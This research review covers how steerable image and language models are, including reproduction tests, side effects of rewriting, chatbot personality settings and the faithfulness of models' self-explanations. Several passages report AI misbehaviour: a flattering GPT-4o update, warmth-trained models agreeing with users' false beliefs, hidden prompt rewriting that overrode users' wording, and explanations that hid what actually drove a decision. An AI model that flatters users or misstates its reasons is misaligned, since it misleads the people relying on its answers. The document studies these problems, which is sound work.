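The researchers created each goal image by giving a model a random caption from a dataset of image descriptions. A participant saw the image and had five attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts, and saw the result after each attempt. In total, 277 people worked on 554 goal images from ten models, including versions of DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Flux.

Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with each result if they had wanted the goal image. They rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory. They would have been very satisfied with only 10% and very unsatisfied with 27%. Ratings differed little between models, and larger versions of a model did only slightly better than smaller ones.

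Practice over the five attempts didn't help much either. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%.

Vague prompts were only part of the problem. Raters also compared each participant's first prompt with the goal image and the image the model generated from that prompt. In 54% of cases, they thought the prompt described the goal image better. These participants had described what they wanted reasonably well, but the model generated a different image.

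Chance also affects whether people can reach the goal image. An image model starts from random noise, determined by a number called the seed, and gradually turns it into a picture. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, so even the original caption might not reproduce the goal image. Participants did not know the goal's seed, and neither would a user with an image in mind. When Vafa and colleagues let people choose seeds as well as prompts in a further experiment, average similarity to the goal hardly changed (0.674 compared with 0.672).

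### How much of the improvement was luck

The 62% figure compares only the first and fifth images, but a participant's best attempt may have come in between. On DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people, participants' best images scored 23% higher on average than their first.

The best of several attempts will usually beat the first even if the person learns nothing. If five attempts received random scores between 0 and 1, the first would average 0.5 and the best of the five 0.83.

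To estimate this effect, Vafa and colleagues used *blind rewriting*. They gave the language model GPT-4o the first prompts of 100 participants and asked for four variations of each. GPT-4o saw neither the goal nor any of the images. The best image from its four rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people made with their four further attempts. With 20 rewrites, the figure rose to 87%.

The researchers treat this as the share of people's progress that chance could explain. That share may be somewhat too high, because they asked GPT-4o for *more detailed* variations, and adding detail may be a good strategy in itself. Even so, people who could see the goal and every result did less than twice as well as a program that had access to neither.

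Players made similarly unreliable progress in an earlier reproduction game. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) recorded 51,026 prompts from an online game in which players tried to match a target image and saw a similarity score after each attempt. Changing a prompt improved the score 48.6% of the time on average. The average score still rose from 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100, because players could keep trying and build on what had worked. *ArtWhisperer* therefore measures steerability by the expected number of attempts needed to score above 80. If every attempt had a one in five chance of doing so, the expected number would be five.

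People learn something about a model by using it. Jahani and colleagues ran prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which produced only 51% of the newer model's advantage. The rest came from DALL-E 3 users adapting to the model, partly by writing prompts that were 24% longer. However, the total advantage was only 0.19 standard deviations, so adapting contributed about 0.09.

Automatic rewriting can also make results worse. By default, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. Jahani and colleagues left this feature on for some participants without telling them, and it erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target image. Unlike blind rewriting, which gives a person more images to choose from, this hidden step replaced the person's own instruction. It also made trial and error less informative, because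 users did not know which words had produced the image.

### Reproducing a headline

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original into the rewritten version. They could use words from the original, but not words that appeared only in the rewritten version, so that they couldn't dictate the answer.

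Across 118 goal headlines, raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

The ban on the goal's own words makes these results harder to apply to everyday use, where someone who wanted a particular word in a headline would just type it. One goal headline called the son of the actor James Gandolfini the "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon". The participant could not write "Sopranos", and apparently tried to hint at it by asking the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice. The model responded with a headline about "High Notes of Heredity". "Sopranos" appeared in the fourth attempt but was gone in the fifth, after the participant had asked for simpler words and the artist's name.

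The study is better evidence about qualities that are hard to name, such as a particular mix of seriousness and irony. The lost "Sopranos" is also a small example of how asking for one change can undo another.

### Newer models

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have repeated the reproduction test on the latest ones, so the 60% figure may well be out of date.

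*AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-writing skill, comes closest to testing this. Some of its tasks ask people to imitate a target image, and two experts had each reproduced every target, though not necessarily with every image model in the benchmark. The 48 participants wrote one prompt per task and saw no results. The researchers generated four images from each prompt, kept the best and checked it against a list of 10 to 20 features of the target.

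With OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, novices' images had 43.8% of the target's features, and skilled users' images had 70.4%. Both groups used the same image model, so the difference must come from how they steered it. Three leading language models, including GPT-5.2, scored between 66% and 78% when given the target and asked to write the prompt themselves.

A language model can therefore do much of the describing if the user has a picture to show it, but the models did worse than people with written requirements. When participants had to turn a list of requirements into a prompt for GPT-Image-1, novices met 62.8% of them and skilled users 81.5%. Pasting in the task description unchanged would have met 69.6%. Prompts by the three language models met fewer than half, which the researchers attribute to a conflict with GPT-Image-1's internal prompt rewriting. The hidden rewriting that caused trouble in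 2023 was evidently still a problem with this model, although OpenAI had released a successor by December 2025.

### Choosing instead of describing

People often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it, so Vafa and colleagues designed another way of steering. The user writes a first prompt, then the system suggests two variations of the image, and the user picks one or keeps the current image. After four rounds, the user has taken as many steps as someone who wrote five prompts.

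The system makes a variation by mixing fresh noise into the noise used to generate the current image. A little new noise changes details, while a lot can change the whole picture. In one version, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to learn how much noise to add in each round. They ran 60,000 practice sessions with a simulated user who always chose the image most similar to a goal hidden from the system.

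They then compared three ways of steering with 500 people and one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The goal images were either varied, like those in the first study, or geometric tile patterns, which are especially hard to describe in words. The table shows how much closer the last image was to the goal than the first image was, measured with DreamSim.

| Way of steering | Varied images: average gain | Varied images: share improved | Tile patterns: average gain | Tile patterns: share improved |
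|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing, with trained amounts of noise | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Choosing with trained amounts of noise more than doubled the average gain from rewriting prompts for both kinds of image. The exact ratio is uncertain because the gains from rewriting were small and had large margins of error.

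The comparison also favours choosing, because a person who chooses can keep a good image until the end, while a person who rewrites prompts has to submit a new prompt each time and is judged on the last image, even if an earlier one was better. A fairer test would let both groups submit their favourite. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an old, small model, and this method needs access to a model's internal noise, which many commercial services do not give.

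The suggestions work like previews because users see both results before choosing one. The system has to generate every option in full, but this is practical with two images per round.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users choose between sample images and records their choices in writing. If a user types "an app icon for hiking", the system might ask what the main element should be and show icons with mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. It adds the user's choice to an editable list of requirements, which a language model uses to write the final prompt. The sample images for each question share a seed, so they differ mainly in the feature the question is about.

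The system picks questions whose answers it can't predict and which matter for the result. It scores each question as

value = *α* × *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

*α* is the importance of the feature, and the sum runs over the possible answers, each with its estimated probability *p*. If four options for the main element are equally likely, *H* is 2. If the system is 90% sure that the user wants a plain background rather than a patterned one, *H* is 0.47. If both features were equally important, the system would ask about the main element first.

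The formula for choosing questions may add little to the benefit of asking them. In a test with 29 design tasks and simulated users, the original prompts scored 0.471 on one measure of similarity to the intended image. The score rose to 0.596 when a language model chose the questions without the formula, and to 0.613 with it.

In a study with 128 people, those who answered such questions rated the system 19.8% higher than those who wrote their own prompts. The ratings covered the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps that make up the gulf of envisioning. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the two groups, although some people felt constrained by the options or wanted to skip questions.

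These participants chose what to make, so their ratings are not directly comparable with a reproduction test. One person asked for a large, bright bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed, and ended up with pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture. The questions may have revealed tastes this person already had, or they may have changed the person's goal to fit what the system offered. Either could make someone happier with the result, but only the first means the system was easier to steer towards the original goal.

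### Fewer possible outputs, easier steering

A model that could produce only one image would be perfectly steerable, because every user would get the best image it can produce, but it would be nearly useless. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder form of this trade-off by limiting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds instead of the usual 4.3 billion or so. They took the goal images from the same restricted versions of the model.

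With fewer seeds, people got closer to their goals. But the restricted versions were worse at approximating 50 images from other companies' models, so their producibility gap was larger. With a single seed, the same prompt always gives the same image, so a user who edits a phrase can see what the edit did. This meets the third of the five conditions for a useful preview, but it reduces variety.

The trade-off is not a law. DALL-E 3 can produce better images than DALL-E 2, and people did not find it harder to steer.

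A recommender can only suggest items from its catalogue, so someone can check whether the catalogue contains a suitable one. The Dutch pupils ran into a producibility gap because their platform had no easier exercises, and its developers could have found the gap by looking through the exercises. Nobody can check a language model this way, because it could write far more than anyone could look through.

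Still, users cannot always reach an item that is in the catalogue. On the toy practice site, the pupil can put the equation puzzle first by choosing a middle position on the slider. But if the puzzle's need and challenge values were both 0.5, it would score 0.5 at every position. At least one of the other two items, the fractions drill and the geometry proof, would always score 0.55 or more, so the pupil could never move the puzzle to the top.

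*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) tested which films users could reach in recommenders with 10,681 films. The paper calls a film reachable if some change to a user's ratings would make the system recommend it. In the simplest model, which described each film with 16 numbers, the test confirmed that only about 60% of the films were reachable. The test can miss reachable films, so the true share may be higher. With 256 or 512 numbers per film, the confirmed share was about 99%, but users may have to rate many more films to have that much influence.

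When a system chooses partly at random, we need to know how likely a user is to reach an output, not just whether they can. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) measures how likely a system is to recommend an item if the user takes the best available action. The same measure makes sense for a language model, because even the best prompt may produce the desired kind of text only some of the time.

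Designers can also give users of a generative model a catalogue to browse. *OnomaCompass* (Okamura, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) does this for textures, which are hard to describe. It shows a map of 676 generated textures beside a map of 235 invented words whose sounds suggest textures, and selecting an item on one map highlights related items on the other. Users can preview a texture on a vase or headphones, and add new textures by generating a transition between two existing ones.

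Eleven people used both this system and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which they steered by writing prompts. They reported that the maps took less mental effort and were less frustrating, but they rated the prompt-based tool as more usable, and some had trouble navigating the maps. They had no goal image to reproduce, so the study can't show whether the maps brought them closer to a texture they already had in mind.

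## Changing one property of a text changes others

The steerability gap shows how far a result is from the goal, but not which properties are wrong. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) separate two kinds of error: changing the requested property by the wrong amount, and changing other properties. They tested GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models on rewriting tasks. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but every model had large side effects.

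### Measuring where a rewrite goes wrong

The researchers describe each text by four properties, which a program calculates with fixed rules. They scale each property so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of its values in a varied collection of texts.

| Property | What the program measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Words per sentence and syllables per word, converted to a US school grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
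| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles compared with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | How many words pass before repetition becomes frequent | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

The four numbers give each text a position in what the researchers call a *goal space*. A request is a move from that position to the one the user wants.

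Suppose a teacher has a text that scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. The teacher wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7, from about grade 6 to grade 10, without changing the formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both.

*Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the output and the goal. The output is 0.1 too low in difficulty and 0.3 too high in formality, so the error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

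*Miscalibration* is how far the output overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The teacher asked for an increase of 0.4 and got 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

*Orthogonality* is the distance the text moved at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total distance it moved. The text moved 0.3 in the requested direction and formality also rose by 0.3, so the total distance was √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 and the orthogonality was 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71. A score of 0 means the whole change was along the requested line, and 1 means none of it was.

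Other outputs for the same request show how the measures differ:

| Output (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3 (unchanged) | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

Orthogonality is 0.71 in both of the first two rows, although formality rises by 0.3 in one and only 0.1 in the other, because it measures the share of the change that is not in the requested direction rather than the size of the side effect. A model can also get a perfect score by returning the text unchanged.

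### The test with 2,048 requests

For the main test, the researchers took 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, and generated 32 requests for each. Every request called for changes of between 0.1 and 0.7 in three of the four properties. For example, a prompt might call for a longer and more formal text with less diverse language. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and included instructions to change nothing else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Because these words are vague, the researchers sorted the changes into matching bands before calculating the errors.

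Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.455 for the version with 70 billion. Orthogonality improved much less. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B. At that score, the text changes about as much in other directions as in the requested one.

Some of that off-course change was in properties the user had asked to change. For example, if a user asks for equal increases in length and formality and only length increases, orthogonality is also 0.71. Because every request involved three properties, the score combines changes to properties the user didn't ask to change with requested changes in the wrong proportions.

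The results for reading difficulty and formality are clearer evidence of side effects. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text without asking for a change in formality, formality tended to rise too. The model also did worse when asked to move the two properties in opposite directions, for example towards a text that is harder to read but less formal. Its median steering error was 0.535 on these requests, compared with 0.404 when both properties were supposed to move in the same direction. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test had the same weakness.

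A text that is both difficult and informal is unusual but possible. Long sentences raise the difficulty score whatever words they contain, and pronouns, verbs and adverbs lower the formality score, so a rambling anecdote told in one very long sentence could score as both.

### Better prompts, more attempts and further training

Chang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added specific advice to the prompt, such as combining short sentences, and removed the instruction not to make other changes. Orthogonality remained high with every kind of prompt they tried.

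Generating several answers and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four answers per request, the small model's median error was 0.404, lower than any model in the test achieved with one answer (GPT-4.1 came closest, at 0.429). The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Each doubling of the number of answers lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 answers can't have brought it below about 0.25. This method also needs a program that can score every answer against the exact goal. Without one, a user would have to read up to 128 rewrites.

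The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that were close to the goal. They simplified the task to two properties, reading difficulty and formality, only one of which was to change in each request. The table shows average results for 1,024 requests on texts outside the training set.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
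|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original, best of 128 answers | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training more than halved the steering error but did not reduce orthogonality, the measure of side effects. This comparison favors the original model because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which caused no side effects. The trained model stopped doing this. Training the model only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them but raised miscalibration above 1, which is worse than leaving every text unchanged.

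The researchers also tested requests to change both properties. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.114 higher when the request went against the usual pattern. After training, the gap was 0.005. They see this as a sign that the model had learned to control the two properties more independently. But the gap closed mostly because results got worse for requests that followed the pattern, from 0.216 to 0.322. Results for requests that went against it barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

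### Formulas, single requests and older models

A higher reading-difficulty score may not mean that a text is harder to read. In one rewrite, the trained model was asked for a less formal text and replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted". The score rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6 because filler phrases lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. This increase counts as a side effect, but many readers would probably find the slang no harder than the original.

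Fixed rules have the advantage that anyone can check them. When the researchers asked a language model to compare original texts with their rewrites, it agreed with the rules about 84% of the time on length, 73% on difficulty and formality, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. This was the same small Llama model, so a disagreement does not show whether the model or the rule was wrong.

The test allowed only one request per text. In practice, a user could reply that the text had become too formal, but the correction might have side effects too. The newest models in the test date from the first half of 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026, which may well do better.

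Some evidence from 2026 is consistent with this, though it also comes mostly from small models. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 style words that researchers often put in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "expert" and "concise". Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5-mini each answered the same messages with and without an instruction such as "Please be concise". Qwen3 8B also judged which answer was more expert, which was more helpful, and so on. If an instruction had no effect on a quality, the answers written with it would win about half of these comparisons.

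Answers written under the instruction to be concise won only 26% of the comparisons for expertise and 23% for helpfulness. Some of this loss is unavoidable because a short answer has less room for expert detail, and a user who wants brevity may accept it. The judge, a small model, may also have been biased towards longer answers, and no people rated the answers.

Asking for both qualities sometimes helped. Adding "expert" to "concise" for Llama 3 raised the win rate for expertise from 28% to 71%, but lowered the rate for conciseness from 81% to 48%, about what it would be with no instruction. Adding "efficient" to "polite" for Qwen3 improved both qualities. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal numerical state, can also have side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) presents a set of tests for them.

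GPT-5-mini had only weak side effects when people asked for help with a task, so stronger models may be better at keeping styles separate. But very specific requests may remain difficult, since *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that control gets worse as the requested behaviour becomes more specific.

### Personality settings in chatbots

Some chatbots offer style instructions as ready-made settings. ChatGPT gained more of these settings after two changes in 2025 that many users disliked. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an update in April made GPT-4o so flattering that many users called it unusable. In August, many complained that its successor, GPT-5, lacked the personality they had become attached to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend only if the user wanted it to.

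By September 2026, OpenAI's help pages listed a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) dates these four settings to December 2025. Each setting can be more, less or default, so with the seven styles they allow 7 × 3<sup>4</sup> = 567 combinations.

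OpenAI says that a personality affects how ChatGPT communicates, but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, reducing warmth makes the tone more neutral without changing the length or completeness of responses. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the warmth setting should have an orthogonality close to 0.

The company's sample answers suggest that tone is hard to separate from content. Its warmer and cooler tips for a job interview are both 26 words long, but only the cooler version recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. Another example is about whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. The default answer begins "Technically… maybe", while the Candid one begins "Short answer: not really". Single examples can't show that the setting caused these differences, but they give users who compare styles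 a reason to check the advice as well as the tone.

The samples are a simple preview that users can read before choosing a style. But they answer OpenAI's questions instead of the user's, and they don't show how several settings work together. Saved memories and written instructions can also weaken or override a personality, so two people who choose Friendly may get noticeably different answers.

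Other companies rely more on written instructions. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announced that its chatbot Claude would lose its styles menu and the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets. Users can instead describe a style in their general instructions or save it as a skill to switch on when needed. Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announced that saved preferences for style, tone and formatting would apply in Gmail, Sheets and several other places as well as Docs.

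A user can save up to 1,000 instructions for Gemini, and Google explains how to check whether an answer used them. The check doesn't show what the answer would have been without them.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

A side effect on accuracy would matter more than one on length or formality. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; preprint 2025) tests whether warmth affects accuracy.

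The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Both the original and retrained models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness.

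Warm models were also more sycophantic: they agreed more often with users who were wrong. When a user included a false belief with a question, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

The researchers made several comparisons to check whether warmth caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, neutral style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Warm answers were shorter on average, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. On standard tests of knowledge and maths, warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

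Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to connect warmth with agreement from human writing, since people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others. If so, the two go together for much the same reason that difficulty and formality might.

### A user's setting may have a different effect

Selecting more warmth probably adds an instruction to the model's input, and it does not retrain the model. A smaller experiment in the same study is therefore more relevant. The researchers gave three of the original models a prompt asking for warmth, without further training. Accuracy could still fall, but by less and not as consistently. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B when users expressed incorrect beliefs.

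Even this experiment may not match what ChatGPT's warmth setting does. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025 preprint) includes the full prompt, which told the models to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend and to validate the user's feelings. OpenAI describes its setting more modestly, as a sincere, kind and friendly tone, and may have trained its newer models to stay accurate in every style. The study didn't test any consumer chatbot's own settings, so it gives a good reason to test them but can't predict what those tests would find.

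Whether a persona appears to increase sycophancy may depend on what it is compared with. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with 275 personas, or characters for a model to play. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic. However, models were generally less sycophantic with a persona than without one. If ChatGPT's personalities worked the same way, Friendly could be more sycophantic than Cynical but less sycophantic than the default.

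Users are unlikely to discover an effect on accuracy by trying out the settings. If more warmth raised the error rate from 15% to 22%, someone who asked ten questions with each setting would get on average only 0.7 more wrong answers with the warmer one, and would have to know the right answers to notice. A tester would need about 480 questions per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could easily run that many, and some of the questions should include a user's mistaken belief, because the warm models made the most errors on those.

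## Asking a language model what would change its answer

A user could ask the model what would have changed its answer instead of comparing settings over hundreds of questions. A reply such as "I would have given more detail if you had told me you were a nurse" is useful only if the model would have done so. Such claims are easiest to check for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a few categories, such as "approve" and "refuse".

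### The smallest change that reverses a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. A rejected applicant would learn what change would have led to approval, and the company would not have to explain how its model works internally.

Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f*(*x*) the model's score and *y*′ the score the applicant needs. The method looks for changed data *x*′ that make this sum as small as possible:

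λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first part measures how far the new score is from the target. The second part, *d*, measures how much the data have changed. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters, and the researchers raise it step by step until the new score is close enough.

Suppose a bank calculates a score as income minus half of existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves a loan if the score is at least 30. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £8,000 scores 26, so the bank refuses. With an income of £34,000, the applicant would score 30 and get the loan. Paying off the whole debt would also bring the score to 30.

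Wachter and colleagues compare the sizes of possible changes by dividing the change in each value by how much that value typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £4,000, the raise has a distance of 4/10 = 0.4 and paying off the debt has a distance of 8/4 = 2, so the method picks the raise. With λ at 0.1, it stops at an income of £33,500, which is not quite enough. With λ at 1, it reaches £33,950, and it gets closer to £34,000 as λ grows.

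Anyone who can use the classifier can check this explanation by entering an income of £34,000 and running the classifier again. Another run at £33,900 would show that a slightly smaller raise is not enough. Neither check requires knowing the formula.

This also works for models that are too complicated to read. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They calculated what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. For both Black students, the changes were a higher exam score and being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

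A correct counterfactual still describes only the classifier. The applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt than to get a raise, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals. A raise might also require a new job, which could change other information the bank uses.

Google's What-If Tool is an interface for such checks. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a way for practitioners to test a model in hypothetical situations with little programming. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), a user can select one case, such as a loan applicant, see its counterfactual and adjust the values to explore what could have happened. This what-if explanation resembles the slider on the toy practice site, but it is for data scientists instead of the people the decision affects.

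### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Language models can explain their answers, and a good explanation should help people predict how the model will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there.

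The researchers generated up to ten related yes/no questions for each explanation. People judged which answer the explanation implied, and the researchers left out questions that the explanation did not settle. The model's real answer matched the implied one in 77% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and type of explanation, while guessing would be right about half the time. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers, so users can't identify the reliable ones by how convincing they sound.

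*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also measured how well people did without the explanations, which Chen and colleagues had not done. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Seeing each question a second time may also have raised their confidence.

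Tests on newer models give more positive results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, the original model's answer for a case that differed in at most two details.

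The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They were also more helpful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that other models lack, but the other models' explanations still produced most of the gain.

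Some explanations were worse than none. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, giving as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A user who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again, and would not have suspected that gender mattered.

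Because the predictors were language models, these gains may not apply to people. No one appears to have repeated the test with the models released in late 2026.

### Asking the model for the change itself

When a user asks what would change an answer, the model has to propose a specific change rather than a general reason, and making that change has to alter the answer.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this with seven open models on six sets of tasks. A model first answered a question, then revised the question so that its answer would change to a given target. The researchers then gave it the revised question in a new conversation.

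The answer to one problem was 16 pounds, the weight of a box of sweets. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26.

When models had to turn a positive short film review into a negative one, or the reverse, 42% to 99% of the revisions had the intended effect, depending on the model. For maths problems, only 0% to 13% did. Part of this failure may be due to the test, because the models had to answer the maths problems without writing out any steps and had to match an exact number.

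The success rates for maths rose to between 17% and 86% when the models still had access to the earlier conversation. That conversation included the target number, so the models may have just repeated it. An interface that checks a model's claim about itself should therefore run the check in a new conversation.

A change can alter the model's answer and still be uninformative. The loan applicant would learn little from hearing that the bank would have approved the loan if their income were £200,000. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured whether the proposed changes were also as small as possible. They built three sets of cases with only two to four features each, such as age and education, and included every combination of values. Once a model had judged all the cases, they could identify, for any case, the nearest one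 with a different answer.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. When they asked for a change of any size, the models usually proposed one that worked but was far larger than necessary. Asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to work, and the average success rate for income predictions fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows the results for o3, whose changes always worked when it was free to choose their size. Overshoot is the unnecessary distance, as a share of the largest possible distance between two cases.

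| What o3 predicted | Average overshoot when asked for any change | Smallest change found when asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 16% | 26.2% |
| House price above $1.5 million | 42% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 17.5% |

In 46% of the cases where o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

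The researchers checked whether the failures had a simpler cause, such as unstable answers. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for a Llama model, and 91.4% of its failed changes failed with every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the cause either, because o3 could always tell which of four cases was closest to a given one. The models seem to have failed because they didn't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, a DeepSeek model never considered whether a change would alter its answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

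Mayne, Kearns and colleagues note that ordinary training does not reward a model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation. Other researchers have begun to change this. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training that makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it would answer if the input changed. In one example, the trained model gave reasons for answering "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion and answered "no". A reader could tell that the model would have answered "yes" without the user's opinion.

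Larger models also do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews so that the models' own verdicts would change. The smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time on average and the largest 89%. When a model first listed the words behind its verdict, its edits were usually smaller and closer to the passages that people considered important. But the edits did not consistently succeed more often, so this method can make explanations look better without making them more accurate.

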